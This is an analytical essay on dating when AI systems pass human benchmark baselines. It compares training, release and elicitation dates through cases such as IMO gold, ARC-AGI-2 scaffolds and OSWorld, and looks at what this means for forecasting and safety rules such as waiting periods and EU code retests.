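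Anthropic's models give a clearer example. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the pre-training losses of Anthropic's models since 2023, which measure how badly each model predicted text before post-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures. But their scores on Anthropic's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

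If all three came from one pre-training run, as the equal losses suggest but don't prove, the gap between the end of pre-training and release would be eight months longer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. The gap between the end of post-training, which produced the weights people used, and release might be no longer at all. Comparing gaps across models therefore requires counting from the same stage each time.

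Kaplan also disclosed the results of models that the company had not released, which developers rarely publish. The table gives the 2026 scores on Anthropic's index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Month | Index score | Released by 4 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 169.9 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | 174.6 | Yes |
| Internal model | August | 175.8 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 177.4 | Yes |
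| Internal model | September | 181.8 | No |
| Internal model | November | 186.3 | No |

Anthropic's strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. The index has no human baseline, but the lag between internal and released models can be measured at any score. An internal model was above 175 in August, and the first released model in the table to pass that score, Opus 5.5, came about a month later, in September. The lag was longer at 180, which an internal model had passed in September and no released Claude model had passed by 4 December.

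The choice of date therefore changes how fast Anthropic seems to have moved. Going from 175 to 180 took about a month by the dates of the internal models, but by release dates it had already taken more than two months and was still incomplete.

Both lags could be longer than they look. The internal models may have finished training before the months in the table, and Anthropic may have had other models that passed these marks earlier. Anthropic also tested its models in their best internal configuration, so customers might not get the same scores from the released versions.

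The evidence doesn't establish that developers now hold models back between training and release for longer than they did in 2022. The wait grew between the two marks on Anthropic's index, but two marks a few months apart are too few to show a trend. Both waits were also shorter than GPT-4's seven months. To match that, an index score of 180 would have to remain unavailable in a public model until about April 2027. However, GPT-4's figure is for one model at another company, while Anthropic's lags run from an internal model to whichever public model catches up with it.

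The wait between training and release could still grow for reasons that have little to do with the models' abilities. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, to leave time for safety tests. If companies delayed public access for similar tests, release dates would fall further behind training dates even if training continued at the same pace.

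Some outsiders see internal models before the public does. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. But METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, so an evaluator may know that AI has passed some mark well before the public chart shows it.

### Could changing lags explain the acceleration of 2026?

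A sudden jump between two releases is weak evidence of faster progress, because a change in the lag before release could produce it. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses Anthropic's graph to estimate that the company's index rose by about eight points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which came out two months apart. A gain that large had previously taken about six months.

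If the two models had finished training six months apart, there would have been no acceleration. But they were released only two months apart, so the lag between finishing training and release would have to be four months longer for Opus 4.6 than for Mythos Preview. Anthropic would therefore have held Opus 4.6 back for at least four months. OpenAI delayed GPT-4 for longer than that, so the length of the delay alone doesn't rule this out.

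*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots OpenAI's pre-training losses against release dates. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

Could shrinking lags have produced this? From February to November 2026, nine months, the faster rate amounts to a fall of about 0.117. Now suppose OpenAI's lag had shrunk over that time from seven months, like GPT-4's, to nothing. The models released in those nine months would then represent 16 months of progress in training, and the loss would have fallen by

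0.117 ÷ (16/12) ≈ 0.088 a year.

That is still four times the old rate. Even an extreme change in lag would account for only about half of the increase, so the rest of the acceleration in pre-training must have another cause.

The newest point on OpenAI's chart needs more care. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the chart as placing models by "release or evaluation date", since an unreleased model has no release date. OpenAI's internal model of November had a loss of 0.732, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released that month, had 0.761. At the recent rate, that difference equals a little over two months of progress. The two models would lie on the same trend if OpenAI had finished training GPT-6.2 Astra two months before the internal model, even though the chart's dates make the difference look like a leap within one month. Cotra and colleagues sensibly left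 the internal model out when they calculated the rate.

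## How long after release can prompts and scaffolds carry a model past human scores?

In late 2025, outsiders got a model past a human baseline less than three weeks after its release by putting it in a scaffold that made it check and redo its work. In principle, this can happen any length of time after release, because somebody can always try a new method on old weights. But people mostly try new methods on the newest models, and a stronger model may soon pass the same baseline without a special prompt or scaffold.

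### How much training is a prompt worth?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure how much such methods add to a finished model. Ten points on one test can mean more than ten points on another, so they converted every gain into training compute, the amount of calculation a developer spends on training. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40% on its own and 55% with a new prompt. If a model without the prompt would need training compute C′ to score 55%, the prompt's compute-equivalent gain is

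C′ ÷ C.

A gain of 5 means that the prompt raised the score on that test as much as five times the training compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues mostly searched published results for cases where a smaller model using a method beat a larger model without it, and ran no experiments of their own. On GSM8K, for example, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model with chain-of-thought prompting beat the 540-billion-parameter version with a plain prompt. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated that chain-of-thought prompting improved results about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would.

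According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, many of the surveyed methods improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. That figure covers only the one-time cost of any fine-tuning. Prompts need no fine-tuning, but some methods made each answer a hundred times as expensive.

The typical gain is probably smaller. Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers may choose tests that favor their methods, and are more likely to publish a comparison with extra training when it makes the method look good. Google had also trained the largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, which exaggerates the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, and estimates from newer models were much lower. The measure is not useful where extra training barely helps. On the MATH benchmark, for example, fine-tuning on cleaner data and taking a majority vote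 was by one calculation worth 1.2 million times as much training compute.

A compute-equivalent gain gives a rough estimate of a method's head start, meaning how long it would take for a later model to do as well without the method. It doesn't predict the lag before someone discovers the method. If the training compute of leading models quadruples every year and nothing else improves, a gain of G equals a head start of log G ÷ log 4 years, which is 14 months for a gain of 5 and 26 months for a gain of 20. Developers also improve their data and training methods, so later models should catch up sooner.

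Many of the surveyed methods involve fine-tuning, so they don't count as elicitation. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to extend the survey to show how the gains grow over time, but concluded that they would need new experiments to get enough data.

### Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, some of the world's best school mathematicians get six problems over two days and must write full proofs. About the top twelfth win gold, and in 2025 five complete solutions were enough for it.

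*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a scaffold that brought Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to gold-medal level. Without it, human graders at MathArena, an independent testing project, had given the model 31.6%, too low for even a bronze medal. That score already included some help, because the model had made 32 attempts at each problem and submitted the one it judged best. With the scaffold, it solved five of the six problems. The paper reports this as about 85.7%, although five out of six is 83.3%.

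The scaffold first has the model write a solution and then review and improve it. Another prompt makes the same model act as a strict examiner, listing errors and gaps without fixing them. The model then revises its proof, and the cycle repeats until the proof passes five checks or the program stops without an accepted proof. Much of the benefit probably came from the extra reasoning this allowed, because Gemini 2.5 Pro can write at most 32,768 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning per request and almost always used them all on its first attempt.

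Google released the model before the July contest, but nobody could test it on the problems until then. Huang and Yang posted their first results that month, from runs in which they told the model to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Contestants get no such hints. Huang and Yang later had the model solve both problems without hints and included those solutions in their paper of 1 October. Under the rules for human contestants, the elicitation date therefore falls between July and 1 October.

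GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August, gives a clearer limit on the lag. It scored 38.1% in MathArena's test but solved five problems with the scaffold, so its lag was at most eight weeks. GPT-5 came out after the contest and its training data might have included solutions, but that would also have helped it in MathArena's test.

MathArena independently tested the scaffold on another contest, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after Huang and Yang had published their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the scaffold, enough for third place among 434 students, and 57.7% without it, enough for 92nd. The model could already beat most of the students on its own, so the scaffold would change the date it passed a human baseline only if that baseline were near the top of the students' scores.

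It is unclear when a released model first reached gold level on the 2025 Olympiad problems with a plain prompt. Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal result with an advanced version of Gemini after the same contest, so Huang and Yang's scaffold was not the only way to reach gold. Later models are hard to judge on these six problems because the solutions are online and may be in their training data.

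### ARC-AGI-2, where the human score is in dispute

ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that o3-preview passed in 2024. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one colored grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In May 2025 no AI system scored above 3%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the technical report on the test.

The official leaderboard lists people at 100%, but this means only that at least two people solved all or part of each puzzle. ARC Prize also gives an average human score of 60%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues for a lower figure on the "semi-private" puzzles, which ARC Prize holds back for official scores. Nine or ten people attempted each puzzle on average, and about 4.8 solved it, so the average person scored between 48% and 53%. They might have scored higher under other conditions,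 because they had 90 minutes in total and earned $5 per solution, which gave them a reason to skip hard puzzles.

The startup Poetiq built a scaffold in which a model writes a program to solve each puzzle, runs it, checks the result and fixes its mistakes. The scaffold then combines several independent runs. It doesn't need an answer key, because a program that fails on the puzzle's own examples must be wrong.

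Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, according to the tracking site AI Stats. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq announced preliminary results two days later. That is too little time to design and test much of a scaffold, so Poetiq must have had most of it ready. By 5 December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified that the scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31.

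The official result is one point above the 53% estimate. With 120 puzzles, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so this is closer to a tie than a clear win for the AI.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro overtook the scaffold on 11 December with a score of 54.2%, according to the listings on There's An AI For That. That was three weeks after Poetiq's announcement and less than a week after ARC Prize published the scaffold's verified score.

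The dates for the 60% baseline are less certain. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) first reported on 29 November that Poetiq had beaten 60% on the public puzzles with models including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, but an update on 25 December described a 75% score with GPT-5.2 as the first to pass 60%. The public puzzles may have been in the models' training data, so a pass on them is weaker evidence than one on the semi-private set. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.2% on ARC Prize's private puzzles in February 2026, without a special scaffold. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

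What counts as a special scaffold isn't always obvious. In a 2026 article on the next version of the ARC puzzles, The Decoder reported that their creator, François Chollet, excludes software "custom-made to solve the benchmark" from official tests of models but allows general settings that any customer can use. By that rule, Poetiq's solver was a special scaffold, but a longer reasoning setting on GPT-5.2 was not.

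### OSWorld, won by about one task

OSWorld tests AI agents on 369 computer tasks, some of which involve several applications. People complete 72.36% of the tasks. When the test came out, the best AI agent completed about 12%.

Simular, a company that makes computer-use agents, was apparently the first to pass the human score. In the update log for *Agent S*, it reported 69.9% on 2 October 2025 and 72.6% on 15 December. The December score was 0.24 percentage points above the human score, or about one task. Simular (2025) attributes the result largely to running several agents on each task and selecting the best attempt.

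Even that margin may not mean much. XLANG Lab fixed more than 300 problems in OSWorld, including ambiguous instructions and scoring errors. If people took the test before those fixes and Simular's agent took it afterwards, their scores aren't strictly comparable.

Simular's announcement doesn't name the underlying model or give that model's score without the method, so the lag is unknown. For a rough comparison, GPT-5 scored 53.6% in another company's scaffold in September 2025, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard. The lag was a little over four months if Simular also used GPT-5, or about three weeks if it used a model from late November.

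Simular later wrote that others had also passed the human rate, but didn't say when, or whether any did so without a special scaffold. It added that agents were still worse than people in speed, cost and reliability. Taking the best of several attempts is also easier on a test than in an office, where an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

### Have the lags shortened since 2022?

The table adds the two models that passed the schoolchildren's score on GSM8K in 2022. "Head start" is the time from the first known pass with the method to a later model's pass without it.

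| Baseline | Model | Released | First known pass with the method | Lag after release | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 60% | PaLM | announced April 2022 | 6 April 2022 | days after the announcement | at most 11 months (GPT-4, without a vote) |
| GSM8K, 60% | code-davinci-002 | between March and 21 May 2022 | 6 June 2022 | 2 to 12 weeks | at most 9 months (GPT-4, without a vote) |
| Olympiad gold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | before July 2025 | July 2025 with hints, by 1 October without | at most 11 weeks after the contest | unknown |
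| Olympiad gold | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | by 1 October 2025 | at most 8 weeks | unknown |
| ARC-AGI-2, about 53% | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | by 5 December 2025 | at most 17 days | about 1 to 3 weeks (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| ARC-AGI-2, 60% (public puzzles) | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | by 25 December 2025 | at most 2 weeks | about 6 weeks (Claude Opus 4.6, private puzzles) |
| OSWorld, 72.36% | not named | unknown | 15 December 2025 | unknown | unknown |

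The table doesn't show that lags have shortened. PaLM's lag was already only days in 2022, but Google's own researchers tested that model and had access to it before anyone else. It is fairer to compare outsiders, who needed between two and 12 weeks for code-davinci-002, at most eight weeks for GPT-5 and at most 17 days for Gemini 3 Pro. These ranges overlap, so the true lag could have fallen a great deal or not at all.

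There is slightly better evidence that the head start has shrunk. PaLM with a vote may have been up to 11 months ahead of a model that could pass with a single answer, while Poetiq's scaffold was ahead by three weeks at most on the semi-private puzzles. PaLM's lead may have been shorter, however, because code-davinci-002 passed without a vote in some tests. Poetiq's lead was also far shorter than the 14 to 26 months that compute-equivalent gains of 5 to 20 times would suggest if models improved only through more training compute. We would expect a shorter lead if developers were improving much besides the size of their training runs.

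The measured lags may be short because newer models soon match scaffolded older ones without a scaffold. Once GPT-5.2 could match the average person on ARC-AGI-2 on its own, few people had much reason to keep building scaffolds for Gemini 3 Pro. Any human baseline that Gemini 3 Pro could have passed with a new scaffold a year after release will probably go unnoticed.

### What a fair sample would need

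All of these cases are successes, so they can't show how often a scaffold gets a model past a human baseline. Suppose that in 100 pairings of a model and a test, the model scores below humans at release. Scaffolds get the model past the human score within a month in ten pairings and later that year in five more, while the other 85 never pass. Someone who collected only the successes would find a typical lag of less than a month, but the chance of passing within a year was only 15%.

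To build a useful sample, researchers would choose the models and tests before seeing any results. They would test every model with a plain prompt on release, and again after perhaps one, three, six and 12 months, using the best public methods available each time. They would keep the spending per task fixed and report every failure. They would record any model that hadn't passed the human score by the end as "not yet", because dropping it would make the lags look too short.

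The researchers would also need fresh questions and continued access to the same weights. To measure each method's contribution, Davidson and colleagues recommend controlled experiments within a single family of models, on tests specified in advance. They also suggest testing methods in combination, because they doubt that the gains multiply. If one method gives a 5-fold gain and another a 10-fold gain, using both probably gives less than a 50-fold gain.

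### Models that learned the trick in training

The lag between a model's release and its passing human scores might shorten because developers now train models to reason step by step. Users of GPT-3 had to discover after its release that asking it to show its working improved its answers, whereas reasoning models show their working without being asked.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from reasoning for longer. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that was probably its starting point. For each test, he plotted the reasoning model's score against the length of its answers and read off what it would have scored with answers as short as the earlier model's. He attributed any advantage over the earlier model at that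 length to the training itself, and the rest to longer reasoning.

| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA, hardest subset | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a math contest | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed only about half of the gain to longer reasoning. They measured the effect of training by switching off the reasoning model's thinking, but Ord points out that the model still wrote about twice as much as the earlier one. Ord's correction seems right, although the exact percentages depend on a single pair of models and on fitting straight lines to scores that can't go above 100%.

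Reinforcement learning taught the later model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, so Ord's estimate doesn't mean that the earlier Sonnet could have made most of these gains just by writing more. If passing the human baseline depends on this ability, the crossing would normally be dated to when the later weights were trained.

Scaffolds can still help models with built-in reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro reasoned at length before answering, yet scaffolds raised their scores from about 31% to human level or beyond. ARC Prize found that models from late 2025 were good enough to benefit from outside software that makes them check and refine their answers. It expects developers to build general versions of this software into their products. That would shorten the lag for today's scaffolds, but outsiders may find new ones.

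### When cost holds up a crossing

Sometimes people already know a method that would work but are held back by the cost of running it. Huang and Yang, for example, solved the first two Olympiad problems without hints by deleting the hints from their prompts, leaving the rest of the code alone and spending more on computing. They had known the method since July, so the delay was not due to having to discover it. They may not have tried to do without hints at first, but the extra cost gave them a reason not to.

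Cost can also determine whether a score counts as matching people. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, people received $5 per solution plus an attendance fee of $115 to $150. They each attempted about 33 puzzles, including easier ones, and solved about 75%, so each solution cost roughly $10. Poetiq's system cost about $31 per puzzle and solved 54%, or $57 per solution. Three weeks after Poetiq's announcement, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, or less than $4 per solution. With a limit of $10 per solution, AI would therefore have roughly matched people on 11 December instead of by 5 December. Similarly, o3-preview passed the human baseline on ARC-AGI-1 only in its expensive setting.

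Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks cost more for people as well as for AI, so whether AI has become less economical depends on its cost as a share of the human cost. Its author suspects that most progress in 2025 didn't depend on raising that share, but that Olympiad gold probably did. The post's charts use invented data, so this is an informed guess.

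Epoch AI replies to Ord that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The ARC-AGI-2 results support this, since the cost of scoring 53% or 54% fell by a factor of 16 in about three weeks. If prices keep falling like that, cost will delay most crossings only briefly. Cost would matter longer for tasks where each attempt is slow as well as expensive. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that calls to the model for planning and checking took up 75% to 94% of the agents' time on OSWorld, so a scaffold that adds more of those calls can make an agent slower even when computing is cheap.

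## Which date fits which purpose?

The training date is best for measuring how fast training advances and for deciding when safety measures should apply. The publication date is better for forecasting scores, and the release date for judging when AI could affect society.

### How fast is training advancing?

To measure progress in training, researchers should date each crossing of the human baseline by when the model was trained. This date leaves out delays in releasing the model and in discovering how to prompt it. Researchers should also test old and new weights with the same prompting method.

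Google's model Minerva shows why the method has to stay the same. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced on 30 June that it had solved 50.3% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, where the best published score had been 6.9%. Google had made Minerva by training PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. But its researchers also put worked solutions in the prompt and took a majority vote among the model's answers, so the 43-point jump reflects both training and elicitation. The comparison is fairer on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school problems, because PaLM had also been tested there with worked examples and a majority vote. PaLM scored 74.4% and Minerva 78.5%, so the extra training seems to have added only about four points. It may well have added more on MATH, which is harder and closer to what Minerva trained on.

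Developers seldom publish training dates. Release dates are a good enough substitute when measuring trends over many years, but over a year or two, a range of possible training dates is better than an exact release date.

Developers could narrow that range without revealing much about their models. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that they file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. This is meant for a safety rule, but each filing would also prove that the weights existed by that day.

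### What score will someone publish by a given day?

Forecasters should predict published scores, because those are the only scores anyone can check at the deadline. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group began a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best MATH score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives their prediction for 30 June 2022 as 12.7%. The actual best score was Minerva's 50.3%, which Google published that day, apparently by coincidence. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

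If Google had published Minerva a day later, the result would have been 6.9%. The forecasters would then have been 5.8 points too optimistic instead of 37.6 points too pessimistic, even though the same models would have existed.

Steinhardt (2023) explains in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the result for the 2023 round was the highest accuracy anyone had credibly claimed for a machine-learning system by the deadline, subject to conditions such as not training on the test problems. This excluded private scores and gains that people could probably have made but hadn't documented. For example, Steinhardt thought several known improvements would have raised the best score on MMLU, but nobody had formally reported using them on that test.

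Suppose the contest had instead asked for the best score that any weights finished by the deadline could reach. Google must have finished training Minerva before writing up the results, so a one-day delay in publication would have made no difference. The forecasters would have been far too pessimistic either way. But the answer on 30 June would have been "at least 50.3%", because somebody might later get a higher score from weights that already existed. Steinhardt could never have settled the question for good, which is a problem for a contest with a $5,000 prize pool on each question.

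Using publication dates means forecasters have to predict companies' publicity schedules as well as their technology, and it gives insiders an advantage. One participant in the later contests knew GPT-4's MMLU result many months before the public did, and did not forecast on that question.

Forecasters can avoid most of the luck of release timing by predicting when a published score will pass a mark, rather than what the score will be on a given day. Asked that question, the forecasters would have predicted a MATH score above 50% about three years too late, and a one-day delay by Google would hardly have changed their error. The score was surprising in any case, since Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety to predict the 2026 score, and 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

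The question also has to specify which tools the AI may use. Soon after the 2023 deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with a tool that ran code. In the discussion of Steinhardt's results, one commenter objected that the people whose scores served as the human baseline had worked without calculators. That seems a good reason not to compare the 84.3% with their scores.

By published scores, AI passed the doctoral student's 40% on MATH on 30 June 2022. It had passed the Olympiad medallist's 90% by 1 January 2025, when *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) recorded a final result of 94.8%. AI therefore took at most 30 months to get from the first baseline to the second.

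### When could AI affect society?

The release date is the earliest day the public could use a model to do better than people at a task. Elicitation dates can be too late for this purpose, because a user may find a good prompt earlier without publishing a score. But a release alone doesn't make an effect likely, since most users won't benefit until somebody has found a method that works and each answer costs no more than a person's would.

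Unreleased models can also affect society, most obviously by helping their developers build stronger ones. On 30 November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The same day, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company would wait only 14 days before using such a model to help build its successors. A model could therefore speed up AI research for months before it had a release date.

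This is a serious objection to relying on release dates alone. The best remedy is to also record the day a developer first uses the model for anything beyond testing. The training date would be a poor substitute, since unused weights don't affect anyone.

### When should safety measures apply?

Safety measures should apply as soon as training produces weights that could be dangerous, because from then on staff can use them and thieves can steal them. But people can often identify this date only in hindsight, so a rule that required proof of a dangerous ability could take effect much too late.

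A developer can deal with this by assuming that a new model is more capable than its test scores suggest, and by testing it again as methods improve. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily as a way of complying with the AI Act, takes roughly this approach. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission in July 2025, has signatories leave a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for later improvements and for tests that failed to show everything the model could do.

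Signatories must also use state-of-the-art elicitation in their tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and extra computing power as examples. It also reports that in some published weapons-related tests, a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. That would be too generous for comparing a model with people, but it makes sense for a dangerous task, where one success may be enough.

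If a signatory has good reason to think its case for a model's safety no longer holds, it must update its report to the EU's AI Office. The reasons can include further post-training, new tools, more computing power per answer or better ways of testing models. A company that plans to sell a changed version must finish the new assessment first.

There is also a fixed timetable. A signatory must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, based on a full risk assessment, though it can reuse parts that are still valid. It can skip the update if:

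- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed;
- it will bring out a more capable model in less than a month; or
- the model counts as at least as safe as one already judged safe.

The exemption for unchanged capabilities leaves a gap. If somebody finds a new prompt for an old model, a company could argue that the model's capabilities haven't changed and skip the retest that would show what the model can do with that prompt. The duty to respond to better testing methods should cover this case, but only once the company knows about those methods. It would be safer to exempt a model only after retesting it with current methods.

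*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a comment in the German parliament's lobby register on a draft of the code, objected that checking every six months whether companies' safety procedures are adequate and followed is too frequent and not based on risk. The final code has companies assess their procedures every 12 months but keeps the six-month timetable for reports on top models.

For prompts and scaffolds, retesting every six months looks too slow. In the GSM8K, Olympiad and ARC-AGI-2 cases, people got models past human scores within about 12 weeks of the model's release or of the contest, so a retest after six months would have come too late each time. These cases are only the successes, but they suggest that companies should retest whenever a promising method appears and use the six-month check to catch what they missed.

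Dario Amodei's proposals for US legislation deal less directly with gains found later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles, including risk assessments and outside testing. The passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Under that rule, finding a better prompt for an old model would not by itself require a new assessment.

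### When would Amodei's waiting period start?

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He doesn't specify in that passage which event starts this period. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) take it to be the end of training. That is the natural reading, but training ends in stages.

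Suppose a developer finishes pre-training on 1 March and post-training on 1 June, and releases the model on 1 July. A 60-day wait counted from the end of pre-training would end on 30 April, before the final weights existed, so it would not delay their use. A wait counted from the end of post-training would end on 31 July, and one counted from release would end on 30 August. Under the release rule, a developer that never released the model could never use it for research, which might push companies to release models early.

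Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. If the clock started 46 days before the final weights were ready, a 60-day wait would in effect be a 14-day one, and the estimated delay would fall from 126 days to 37. These figures come from a forecasting model with many uncertain assumptions, but they give some idea of how much the starting event matters.

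The best day to start the waiting period is probably the day the developer files the hash of the weights it wants to use, as annawang prefers. Each saved version would have its own waiting period, so filing an early version wouldn't shorten the wait for a later one. Filing late would only make the developer wait longer. An auditor could also check the filing date, whereas a developer's statement that training has ended is hard to check.

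This clock wouldn't restart if someone found a scaffold that made old weights much more capable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a limit that might cover this, under which developers could use only AIs no more capable than those they had trained a set number of months earlier. It would work only if regulators tested the AI with its scaffold and compared it with what the older AIs could do at the time.

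### How to report a crossing

A report that an AI has passed a human baseline should name the exact weights, the method, the baseline and the cost. It should also give the training, release and elicitation dates, with a range for any date that isn't known exactly. Companies that sign the EU code already have to report how they elicited a model's performance and, where possible, how its scores compare with human baselines. The code's reporting list doesn't include the day training ended or the cost of each answer.

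The following entry is for an invented test of 400 bookkeeping problems.

| | Passing trainees | Passing accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 62%, average of 120 trainees | 88%, average of 40 accountants |
| Weights | Heron 2, launch version | Heron 3, launch version |
| Method | Chain of thought, vote over 20 answers | Plain prompt, one answer |
| Score | 67% (51% with a plain prompt) | 93% |
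| Cost per problem | $0.40 (trainees: $3) | $0.10 (accountants: $8) |
| Best score from older weights | Heron 1, 40% with the same vote | Heron 2, 67% with the vote |
| Training date | 1 February to 1 March 2025 | 1 November 2025 to 1 January 2026 |
| Release date | 1 April 2025 | 1 February 2026 |
| Elicitation date | 1 September 2025 | 1 February 2026 |

The traversal took between eight and 11 months by training date, 10 months by release date and five months by elicitation date. The eight-month figure counts from the latest possible training date for Heron 2 to the earliest for Heron 3, and the 11-month figure counts from the earliest for Heron 2 to the latest for Heron 3. Using one kind of date for Heron 2 and another for Heron 3 could give anything from two to 12 months.

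The range for training covers only the uncertainty about when the developer finished these two models, not the chance that Heron 1 could pass the trainees with a better prompt. The entry should therefore also include the date of Heron 1's last retest and the methods tried.
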